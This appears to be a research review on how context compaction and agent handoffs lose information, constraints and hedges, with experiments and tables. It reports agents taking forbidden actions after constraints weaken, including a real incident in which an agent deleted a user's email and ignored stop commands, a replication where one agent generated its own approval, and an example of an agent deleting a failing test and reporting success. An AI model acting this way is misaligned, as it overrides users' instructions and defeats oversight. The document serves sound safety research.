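*Context Compaction Theory* analyzes how long a summary must be to answer any question from a given set. It translates this into a standard computer science problem in which Alice has the history and Bob has a question that Alice hasn't seen. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob has to answer from it. The length of the shortest message that works is the problem's one-way communication complexity.

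The paper proves that the smallest possible summary for a given error rate has exactly this length. In the proof, the model that writes the summary takes Alice's role and the model that reads it takes Bob's, so any method that solves the summary problem also solves the message problem, and vice versa. Known results about messages therefore apply to summaries too.

Some of these results are discouraging because they limit how short a summary can be. Suppose an agent has listed the outside software packages a project uses, and a user will later ask whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could name any package, so a summary that always allows a correct answer must identify exactly which packages the project uses, which takes about as much space as the original list.

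The paper also compares methods that only select items from the history with methods that can write new text. In the case it constructs, the question is which of $n$ possible items are present. Writing new text takes $n$ bits, one yes or no for each item, while selecting items takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. For 1,024 items, that is 1,024 bits versus 10,240.

These are limits on information, and a real model may do much worse. To test this, the researchers put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize them. The prompt specified that the only later questions would be whether a given address was in the set. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long and described the collection in general terms, mentioning imitation PayPal pages and sites about Canadian hockey, for example. The model then got between 50.5% and 55.5% of the questions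 wrong, no better than guessing. With all the addresses still in context, it got 2% wrong.

A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits for testing set membership, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size. Even the best possible method would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, so the task was very hard at that size. Few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary strings, although "have I already checked this file?" is the same kind of question. The experiment mainly shows that a model told what the questions will be can still write an ordinary prose summary that is useless for answering them.

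The theorem covers a single compaction. Its authors leave open how errors grow when an agent compacts repeatedly.

### A relay through worlds with hidden rules

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* reports the most informative experiment on repeated summaries. On most real tasks, nobody can tell whether a fact is missing from a handoff note because the writer left it out or because the writer never knew it. The experiment avoids this problem by using 56 small text-based worlds whose rules form a list of 323 checkable facts.

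In one of these worlds, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps display the correct dial settings in code. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are set correctly and the agent has already made one other move. If the agent takes more than a few moves, everything stops. The screen shows no instructions, so the agent has to work out these rules from what happens.

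Each attempt at a world is called a life and is scored by the highest of five marks the agent reaches. The starting situation changes between lives, which makes a memorized route useless, but the rules still apply. They also fit into a short note. A DeepSeek model used to check the worlds reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without help and in 95.8% with a designer's note of at most 300 characters.

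The experiment compares four ways of playing eight lives in a row. Each row in the table differs from the next in one respect.

| Design | What the player receives | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the life just played |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
| Record relay | The record of every earlier life | No note |
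| Memory | Its own complete conversation, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note |

Let $R$, $C$, $F$ and $M$ be the average scores of these designs, in the order of the table, over lives five to eight. The difference between the single agent and the relay then splits exactly into three parts:

$$M-R = (M-F) + (F-C) + (C-R)$$

The first part is the drift caused by changing the agent, the second by compressing once, and the third by compressing repeatedly.

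All six models, five from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, did worse in the relay than with memory.

| Model | Relay score | Memory score | Share of learning lost | Lives with memory that match eight in the relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
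| gpt-6-luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share of learning lost is the loss as a fraction of what the memory agent gained over an agent that knew nothing. For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents reached about the same score as one agent did in four lives. The chains learned slowly, but their scores were still rising at the end.

### Where the relay loses its knowledge

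Three models played all four designs on the ten worlds where each had lost the most. The figures below are in marks.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

A new agent given the complete record did about as well as the original agent, and with gpt-6-astra it did slightly better. Letting the writer of each note read the full record, with the same 300-character limit, recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra, 70% for gpt-6.1-sol and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. For gpt-5.6-terra, a single compression accounted for at least as much of the loss as the repetition did.

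The 82% overstates repetition's share a little, because changing agents reduced the total loss from which it was calculated. Repetition accounts for 60% of the loss from the two compression effects alone with gpt-6-astra, and 69% with gpt-6.1-sol. Picking the worlds with the largest losses probably exaggerates the effect as well, since some of those losses will have been bad luck. On all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol lost, or about 61%. Repetition is still the largest cause of loss for the two strongest models, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

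Longer notes also helped. On its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes of 300 characters and 3.83 with ordinary notes of 1,500, slightly more than the 3.47 it scored with short notes written from the record. Notes of 3,000 characters brought no further improvement. A longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain but a later agent may be able to explain. Summaries in real systems are usually much longer than 300 characters, so they may lose less than these notes did, although they also have far more history to cover.

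Changing the writer's instructions made little difference. With gpt-6.1-sol on the same worlds, asking the writer to revise the inherited note raised the score only from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57. At 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain gave 3.49, against 3.83 with the plain request. An instruction to be accurate does slow the loss in rewriting chains, but those chains began with the facts already in the text. Here the writer often didn't have the rule yet, so no instruction could help it preserve the rule.

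### What the notes contained

To check what the notes contained, another model read each note and answered a multiple-choice question about every fact, with "the note does not say" as an option. Two such readers agreed on 91% of judgements. After the first life, gpt-6.1-sol's relay notes correctly conveyed 30% of the facts. This share rose to 50% by the fifth life and stayed there, although the designer's note fitted all the facts into the same space.

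Facts that were right in one note were right in the next 89% of the time. If that rate held at every handoff and lost facts never came back, only 44% would survive seven handoffs. A missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. Wrong statements made up only 6% of the facts in late notes, but the next note repeated a wrong statement 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time.

Access to the record improved the notes as well as the scores. On the 12 worlds with graded notes from both designs, late notes by gpt-6.1-sol stated 47% of the facts correctly when the writer could read the record and 24% when it couldn't. The improvement in play therefore seems to come from better notes.

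The paper's explanation is that notes carry conclusions, while some rules become visible only when an agent compares observations from several lives. These observations look unimportant on their own, so each writer leaves them out and the next agent can't combine them with its own. The losses fit this explanation. In worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve within two lives when it had memory, the relay lost only 0.03 marks. In worlds that took it more than four lives, or that it never solved, the relay lost 1.01 marks. The weaker models lost most in different, easier worlds. A better model would therefore have the same problem on harder tasks that take it several attempts to understand.

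Most of this loss differs from the changes in the battery message, where a later agent altered a fact that someone had stated. In the relay, the knowledge often never formed. Comparing each note with the previous one would find few errors in a chain like this, because what is missing was not in the previous note either.

These effects may be larger or smaller in other work. The worlds are small and artificial, the models come from only two providers, and the tests of different instructions used one model on ten worlds. The full record of eight lives also fit into a prompt, which the record of a week-long software project would not. In an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of people who left each other messages about unfamiliar video games did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But those players could pass on a route as well as a rule, so the comparison doesn't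 show that people are better at handoffs.

### Taking over unfinished code

In programming, unlike in these worlds, the next agent inherits the code as well as the note. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much a note adds. They had Qwen3.6-27B start on 75 real software problems and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 unfinished projects. A second agent then continued each one with either the code alone or the code plus the complete log of the first agent's actions, free-form notes, or notes in a fixed structure.

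The table shows the median number of events (actions and tool results) that the second agent needed, and the share of problems solved.

| Second agent | Code only | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
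| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Any information about the earlier work cut the number of events by 20% to 59%. The effect on success was smaller. The full log raised the success rate for all three models, but notes raised it significantly only for Devstral. Overall success rates are also an imprecise measure here, because 61 of the 181 projects already contained a working fix, so the second agent only had to avoid breaking it.

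Each note in this experiment was written from the full log, so it resembles a single compression in the relay. Comparing results with the log and with the notes therefore gives the effect of compressing once. With the notes, Qwen needed about 12 more events and its success rate was one percentage point lower, while Devstral needed about 50 more events. The full log made the first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for the notes. The study stops after one handoff, so it can't show what happens when the third agent's notes depend on the second's.

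Having only the code caused the most trouble after a failed test. The code shows what the first agent changed, but not which test failed or what the agent was trying to fix. The second agent has to run the tests again to find out.

### Losses before anyone writes a summary

Even a summary written from the full record can only include what reached the record. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, examined their own agent, which diagnoses computer faults from logs of operating-system activity. They identify five points where the software around a model determines what survives:

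- When it delivers a tool's output to the model. The software cut 3,827 of 11,189 results at a fixed length, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window.
- When it limits how many steps an agent may take. Of 554 worker agents, 51% stopped at exactly the limit.
- When it decides how much history to keep between turns. Keeping more raised token use from 303,000 to 545,000 in one comparison.
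- When a worker passes its findings to the agent that writes the verdict. Of the 554 workers, 98 passed on nothing, and the next stage could not distinguish this from having found nothing.
- When the run ends. Here the researchers chose to keep nothing, so that runs would stay independent.

What was cut from the tool output depended on its position, regardless of importance. In the same set of shortened results, a list near the beginning reached the model 99.3% of the time, and one near the end 4.7%. A developer who checks only what the model received would never notice the cuts, because the missing part isn't there to compare.

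In a controlled test, the researchers repaired the software and then reintroduced the cut. The agent found the faulty process in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired version and in all 15 with the cut, but its median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. When the researchers also reversed the order of the data, the median rose to 76, 43% more than with the repaired version. They had predicted that the reversal would make the agent fail, since it removed the faulty process from every process list. The agent still found it because the process was so active that it appeared near the top of other tables.

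On a larger log from a production system, the faulty service was harder to spot. The agent identified it in three of six runs with the repaired software and in none of five with the cut. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the researchers' rule that lost information leads to extra work when there is another way to find it and to errors when there isn't.

### Failure or repeated work

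Liu (2026) tested this distinction more directly in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, using a planning task with a limit of 24 turns. The software kept only the most recent turns, up to a fifth of the history. GPT-5.5 still completed about as many subtasks as it did with the full history (85% compared with 80%), but it made three times as many calls to look up information (63.9 compared with 21.0). A DeepSeek model also made many more such calls at this setting. Its completion rate fell significantly, from 83% to 66%, only when the software kept a tenth of the history.

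Liu then put some of the deleted information back for the DeepSeek model. Restoring facts that the agent could have looked up again cut its total tool calls from 72.9 to 35.8, and it also raised completion because the agent had more turns left for the task. Restoring facts that existed only in the history, such as why an earlier attempt had failed, raised completion from 66% to 78% but left the calls almost unchanged at 69.0. Both kinds of loss therefore reduced completion, but only the loss of facts the agent could look up had an obvious effect on the number of calls.

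The same deletion caused no extra lookups in a second environment, a simulated household. Liu attributes this to the agent's ability to see the relevant objects again as it acts. The agent completed only about 10% of those tasks even with its full history, so the result is weak evidence about whether the deletion would have made a competent agent fail.

Access to files can keep repeated compaction from lowering an agent's benchmark scores much. Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether compaction came early or late, even though GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run on average at the earliest setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers with early compaction and about 0.60 when it came later. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark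 and two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects on the newer models.

Saving the complete history to a file before each compaction did not improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Access to the record helped much more in the relay experiment, but there the writer had the record in its prompt and the next player had only the note. In Salle and colleagues' tasks, most of what the agent needed was already in its own code, and it had to decide to open the saved history.

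A developer who checks only whether tasks were completed will therefore miss much of the loss. Counting repeated searches, file reads and tests would reveal some of it. Neither measure is likely to reveal a lost rule about how to do the work, because an agent that has forgotten a ban has no reason to search for the ban and may finish sooner without it.

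## How requirements turn into suggestions

A handoff can lose a prohibition even when the new message still covers the same topic. In the battery message, the hardware team wrote, "Do not publish the figure until Legal approves it." Suppose the coordinating agent passes this on as "Legal review of the figure is pending." The new sentence is true and still mentions Legal and the figure, but it omits the instruction not to publish. An agent writing the product page could take it as background and publish the figure.

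### Mention and force

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes semantic availability, which means that a message still mentions a piece of information, from operational preservation, which means that the information still governs action. In one example, a reviewing agent finds that nobody has approved sending a summary of a supplier's security controls to an outside party. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing, so it would pass a test of whether it knew this, but it still asks to send the document.

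To track what a handoff keeps, Sun and colleagues describe a constraint by four fields:

$$z = (s, q, o, f)$$

Here $s$ is the stop status (whether the constraint blocks an action), $q$ is the prerequisite that would lift the block, $o$ is the authority responsible for the prerequisite, and $f$ is a fallback the agent may use in the meantime. In the battery message, the stop status is the ban on publishing the figure, the prerequisite is approval, and the authority is Legal. The message includes no fallback, such as publishing the page without the figure. "Legal review of the figure is pending" keeps the prerequisite and the authority but loses the stop status.

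### An experiment with known obstacles

Sun and colleagues invented a set of office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. Each task has an obstacle that forbids an action until it is resolved. A reviewer with access to the full record identifies the obstacle, a writer produces a handoff, and an executor chooses an action from a short list. The executor sees the handoff, the goal and any deadline pressure, but not the policy behind the obstacle.

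The experiment covered 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer correctly identified the obstacle in every episode, so a missed obstacle cannot explain a later failure. When the handoff carried the constraint over directly, the constraint always stayed intact and no executor took a forbidden action. In the other conditions, the writer worked under instructions or pressures that could change the constraint in one of five ways. The table illustrates each change with an invented rewording of the battery message and gives the rates from the experiment.

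| Transformation | Possible result for the battery message | Constraints weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several hops | "Legal review of the figure is pending." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Convergence: agents keep agreeing that the risk is low | "Everyone considers the figure low-risk, though Legal hasn't replied." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: the obstacle becomes a detail of an existing plan | "The page goes live on Friday. Legal's comments can go into the next version." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
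| Ownership deferral: the writer passes responsibility downstream | "Whoever publishes the page may want to check with Legal." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution: an earlier case stands in for permission | "Legal approved the battery figure for last year's model." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A constraint counts as weakened if the handoff turns it into a caveat, defers it, or leaves out something the executor needs in order to respect it. The scoring combines the writer's own labels with a keyword search. Five LLM judges assessed 240 handoffs without knowing the experimental condition. They agreed with the scoring in 93% of cases on whether the constraint could still stop an action, but in only 65% on whether the handoff still identified who was responsible.

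Keeping constraints in a fixed format during compression helped. With this change, the handoffs weakened only 27.8% of constraints, and no executor took a forbidden action.

### More damage, fewer forbidden actions

Multi-hop compression weakened more constraints than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. Sun and colleagues conclude that damage to a message does not predict the risk of the next action, because that action also depends on the executing agent's own rules.

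The content of the messages suggests a more specific reason. Compression mostly leaves gaps, and it removes some fields more often than others. The fallback survived in 46% of the compressed handoffs, which left the executor a safe option. Ownership deferral, by contrast, can give the executor a reason to go ahead. In one example, a stored note looks like an authorization, while nobody in particular is given the duty to obtain approval. An agent that appears to have permission has less reason to hesitate than one that is missing information.

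Part of the difference probably comes from the design, though. The ownership condition has 120 episodes in which the writer produced a single handoff. The compression condition has 72 episodes in which a model wrote a whole simulated chain of agents, including its final handoff, in one response. The rate of forbidden actions was 63% to 90% of the rate of weakened constraints in all five single-handoff conditions with a transformation, and 0% to 45% in all five comparable conditions with simulated chains. This ratio varies more closely with the type of episode than with the type of transformation.

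A separate test of compression, with 48 episodes per version, also makes compression look more dangerous than it does in the main experiment.

| Handoff | Simulated hops | Constraints weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint carried over directly | None | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 1 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 2 | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed handoff | 3 | 100% | 83.3% |
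| Aggressive compression | 4 | 100% | 79.2% |

The compressed handoffs here led to more forbidden actions than ownership deferral did in the main experiment, so developers shouldn't treat compression as the safer of the two. The versions differ in format and framing as well as in the number of hops, and the last two add an apparent consensus in favour of delivering.

The light summaries matter most for monitoring a pipeline because they weakened a quarter of the constraints before any executor did anything wrong. A check on actions alone would have found no problem.

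### Repairing the message or warning its reader

Sun and colleagues then tested two kinds of remedy on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. One kind restored the missing fields to the message, and the other left the message alone and changed the executor's instructions. They ran every handoff through two executor setups, which gives 128 runs per row.

| Remedy | Executor recognized the constraint | Forbidden actions | Handoffs still weakened |
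|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell the executor to check for authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |

The authorization check worked almost as well as the repair, judged by actions alone. But it protects only the executor that receives the instruction. The constraint is still missing from the file, so another agent that later plans from the file without a similar check would miss it. The experiment didn't include such an agent, so the size of this risk is unknown.

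The last column of the repaired row is 0% by definition, because the researchers scored any handoff with all four fields as preserved. The 0% for actions is an empirical result, but an unsurprising one. Restoring the fallback also replaced the handoff's recommended action, so an executor that just followed the recommendation would have acted correctly.

A more informative test restored one field at a time, with 64 new handoffs per version. Without any repair, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Telling them only which approval was missing (the prerequisite) lowered this to 73.4%, while telling them only that the missing approval blocked the action (the stop status) lowered it to 0%. Adding only the responsible authority gave 21.9%, and adding only the fallback gave 10.9%. This is the study's best evidence that mentioning a requirement is different from conveying that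 it is binding. For the battery message, "do not publish the figure" would be a good repair, while "Legal has not approved the figure" would be a poor one.

### Conditions that favour the effect

The executor's standard instructions tell it to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a fallback if the handoff contains an explicit block, and to treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor that follows these instructions will therefore go ahead once a constraint becomes a caveat. The drop from 85.2% to 1.6% after one change to the instructions shows how much they matter. The setup is plausible because developers do build agents that trust the plan they receive, but an agent told to ask when in doubt would probably take far fewer forbidden actions.

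The conditions also deliberately pressure the writer. The 76.7% rate describes what happens when a writer defers responsibility, not how often writers do so in ordinary work. The tasks are synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions, whereas a real agent could ask a colleague or look up the policy. The simulated chains are another weakness because the model writes every stage in one response. It still has the source in view at the end, which might help it preserve the constraint, but it is also writing a story about a chain, which might lead it to exaggerate the loss.

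Averaged over all conditions, the share of weakened constraints ranged from 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of constraints as a writer and never took a forbidden action as an executor. In a smaller set of validation runs, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened only 2.9%. The direction of the effect was similar when the researchers rebuilt the pipeline in the agent frameworks AutoGen and LangGraph, though they ran only eight episodes per condition in each. The size of the effect depends so much on the model and the instructions that developers would have to measure it in their own pipeline.

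### Constraint drift across a whole run

A constraint can also lose its force at points other than the handoff. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, a position paper from May 2026, defines constraint drift as the loss of a safety constraint's "operational force" during a run. A constraint has operational force if the agent has it available when it acts, the constraint is attached to the authority under which the agent acts, the system can check it against the action's actual effect, and an auditor can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action.

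The framework names five modes, each with an example from programming.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory drift | A limit on deleting files becomes a request to clean up |
| Authority drift | An agent with permission to read a production configuration starts to edit it |
| Information-flow drift | A secret key ends up in a message between agents |
| Accountability drift | The log shows that an agent deleted a file but contains no evidence that anyone authorized it |
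| Utility-induced drift | An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success |

Only some of these failure modes involve a change of meaning. Memory drift does, and authority drift often does, for instance when "look into the configuration" becomes "sort out the configuration". An agent that leaks a key or deletes a test may have understood the rule and broken it anyway. The list is more useful for finding where a constraint failed than for explaining why. The modes can also overlap, since a poor summary may cause the leak.

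The paper supports its case with 4,979 recorded runs, taken from an existing collection, in which agents handled private information. A filter on the final answer would have cut the share of runs with a leak in that answer from 27.2% to 2.9%, but the share with a leak in messages between agents would have stayed at 68.8%. As with the light summaries, an acceptable final result can hide an earlier failure. The numbers come from replaying old runs, so they don't show how agents would have behaved if the system had blocked their messages. They also cover only information flow and, more loosely, accountability.

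The paper proposes storing each critical constraint outside the conversation, with a defined scope and an expiry date, and having software check it before important actions. Many instructions are too vague for this, since no program can decide whether an agent was "careful with this data". The paper therefore limits the proposal to constraints that determine whether a critical action may go ahead, and leaves the rest to written policy or human review. That seems reasonable, although someone still has to notice when a casual remark in a chat is a critical constraint.

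### A deleted inbox

The best-known real incident involved such a remark. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction at that point.

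A screenshot of the conversation shows the agent running commands to trash every email older than a certain date that was not on its list to keep. Yue told it to stop three times within three minutes, but it continued, and she ran to the computer hosting it. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had worked on the test inbox for weeks, and that Yue called her trust in it a "rookie mistake". The test inbox could not have revealed the problem if it was too small to trigger compaction.

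The cause is less certain than the events, because the explanation is Yue's own. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find but might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages telling it to stop, since those arrived while it was deleting. Sources differ on how much the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

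The instruction had existed only in the chat. The agent later added it to a memory file that survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

### Recreating the incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction alone could produce this behaviour. They gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and instructed it not to act until told to. When the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted user then wrote "keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued the task from each one five times.

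No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%). Groups of five sessions shared a summary, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide, but it makes Yue's explanation quite plausible.

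Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one, the agent generated its own approval. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Deletions probably continued partly because compaction can change the task as well as drop the rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues print, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary gave the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A repeated instruction to wait then conflicts with the task in the summary.

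*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same average rate with different tasks. Agents from seven model families received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. They never broke the rule when they could see the full history, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

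Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it. Nothing else changed, so the missing rule is more clearly the cause of the violations here than in the inbox experiment. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that read it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. A developer who uses a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make an otherwise reliable agent break rules more often.

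Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to an organization. Violations of rules about spending limits, recipients or server regions rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's personal data. Models learn the general norms in training and mostly follow them without a reminder. They don't learn in training that a particular company requires approval for purchases above $100, so they can follow that rule only while it is in the context.

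### Which instructions summaries drop

Salle and colleagues measured how often compaction loses instructions from real users. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 coding sessions from a public dataset, and an LLM judge to check whether each one survived in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They dropped 6.2% of the instructions that specified a feature to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. With a second judge from another developer's model family, the overall loss was 24.5% and the pattern was the same.

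Their explanation is that a model cannot continue without knowing which feature comes next, but can continue without knowing that the user wanted to review each phase. The agent's files widen this difference in practice. If the summary omits a feature request, the half-finished feature still shows roughly what the user asked for, but nothing in the code shows that the user wanted a certain file left alone.

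Summaries can drop constraints even when the prompt asks for them. In another part of the study, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the old program in a new one. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped about two. The choice of model again made a large difference, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7.

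Wang and colleagues report a much greater loss in their main benchmark, where only 17% of constraints survived on average. They inserted rules such as "use metric units" into long, mostly unrelated histories and used mainly small open models. The summaries averaged less than 1% of the original length. The real sessions came from Claude Code, and their constraints concerned the work at hand. The 81% figure is probably the better guide to current coding agents, although it comes from one product.

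Results from the same benchmark suggest that users can help a rule survive by introducing it as an important constraint. On one set of histories, this raised the rule's survival from 9% to 22% with one summary prompt and from 24% to 38% with another. Bypassing the summarizer worked far better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy lasting instructions into a list, and attach the list to every summary. The lists retained 90% to 95% of the constraints. A rule that survives can still fail to stop an agent, as in the inbox sessions with a repeated instruction.

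### Why task benchmarks miss the loss

Most benchmarks for agents test the agent's finished code or grade its report, so an agent that broke a rule along the way can score as well as one that didn't. Typical benchmark tasks also let agents reread their files. They have a fixed goal and no user who adds conditions halfway through, so they leave out many of the instructions that compaction tends to drop.

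Salle and colleagues rescored their runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores had stayed roughly flat as compactions increased, but the new scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. However, longer runs have more time to break a rule as well as more compactions, and there were few violations. The comparison shows that ordinary scores do not reveal violations, but it provides little evidence about whether compaction causes them.

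Monitoring can also miss violations if it checks only some of the rules. In Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, agents read eight formatting rules at the start of a long debugging session. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. With Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the incident number appeared in every response. A developer who monitored only the incident number would have concluded that the agent was following its instructions.

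Nobody summarized or rewrote the rules in this experiment, so the ban's wording was still in the context when compliance with it fell. Three of the four models with detailed data showed the difference, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. Gamage argues that bans on disclosing passwords would weaken in the same way, but the study didn't test any. Language models have a strong habit of using bullet points, especially in the long incident report the agents wrote at the end, so a ban on something models rarely do might hold up much better.

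### When a lost rule leads to a violation

Agents don't always break a rule that a summary drops. In the program-rebuilding runs, they broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, counting each rule once per compaction. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Among constraints that did, agents broke 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the kept ones. Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). With Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 runs that broke a rule had done so before the first compaction, so compaction can't have caused those early violations.

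These results seem to conflict with Chen's, but the tasks differ. Each of Chen's runs ends with a request that would be ordinary if the rule didn't forbid it. Agents that had never received the rule carried out the request in 47% of runs. In the rebuilding task, an agent that has lost the ban on internet access may have no need to go online. The harm from losing a constraint therefore depends on how strongly the remaining task leads the agent towards the forbidden action. Yue's request led strongly towards deletion, because without the instruction to wait, a list of emails to delete looks like an unfinished task. To find out whether a pipeline preserves a constraint, a developer should end the test with a request that the constraint forbids. Otherwise, an agent that has lost the constraint will usually look as compliant as one that still has it.

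## How guesses turn into facts

A factual claim can lose its qualifications in a handoff, much as a requirement can lose its force. The hardware team wrote that battery life "may reach 15 hours in lab tests". Several handoffs later, the product page might read "lasts 15 hours". The number is the same, but readers would now expect 15 hours rather than at most 15 hours.

Two parts of the original sentence besides the hedge "may" limited the claim. "Reach" presents 15 hours as a maximum, and "in lab tests" identifies the evidence. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, list similar devices: hedges such as "could", verbs such as "suggest" that don't commit the writer to what follows, and attributions such as "according to".

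Removing hedges also affects later steps. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, argues that readers of an overstated claim are entitled to use it as a premise for further reasoning. An agent that reads "lasts 15 hours" can conclude that the device outlasts a 13-hour competitor by two hours. The next agent would see nothing in that conclusion to suggest that the 15-hour figure was a guess.

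### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues use the term certainty distortion for changes in expressed certainty when a model rewrites a text and should preserve its meaning. Let $c(x)$ be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$, the difference is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which $\delta$ is not zero. It splits into the share in which certainty rose and the share in which it fell. The rate doesn't measure the size of a change, so a slight shift in tone counts as much as a guess that becomes a fact.

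Nobody can observe $c$ directly. Earlier classifiers estimate it for one text at a time and miss small changes. One scored a finding with the word "demonstrate" at 0.989 and a version with "definitively prove" at 0.998. Belem and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 mini as an LLM judge to compare two texts side by side. The judge isn't told which text is the original. It reasons about the wording of each and picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judges every pair once in each order, and the pair counts as a tie if the two answers point to different texts.

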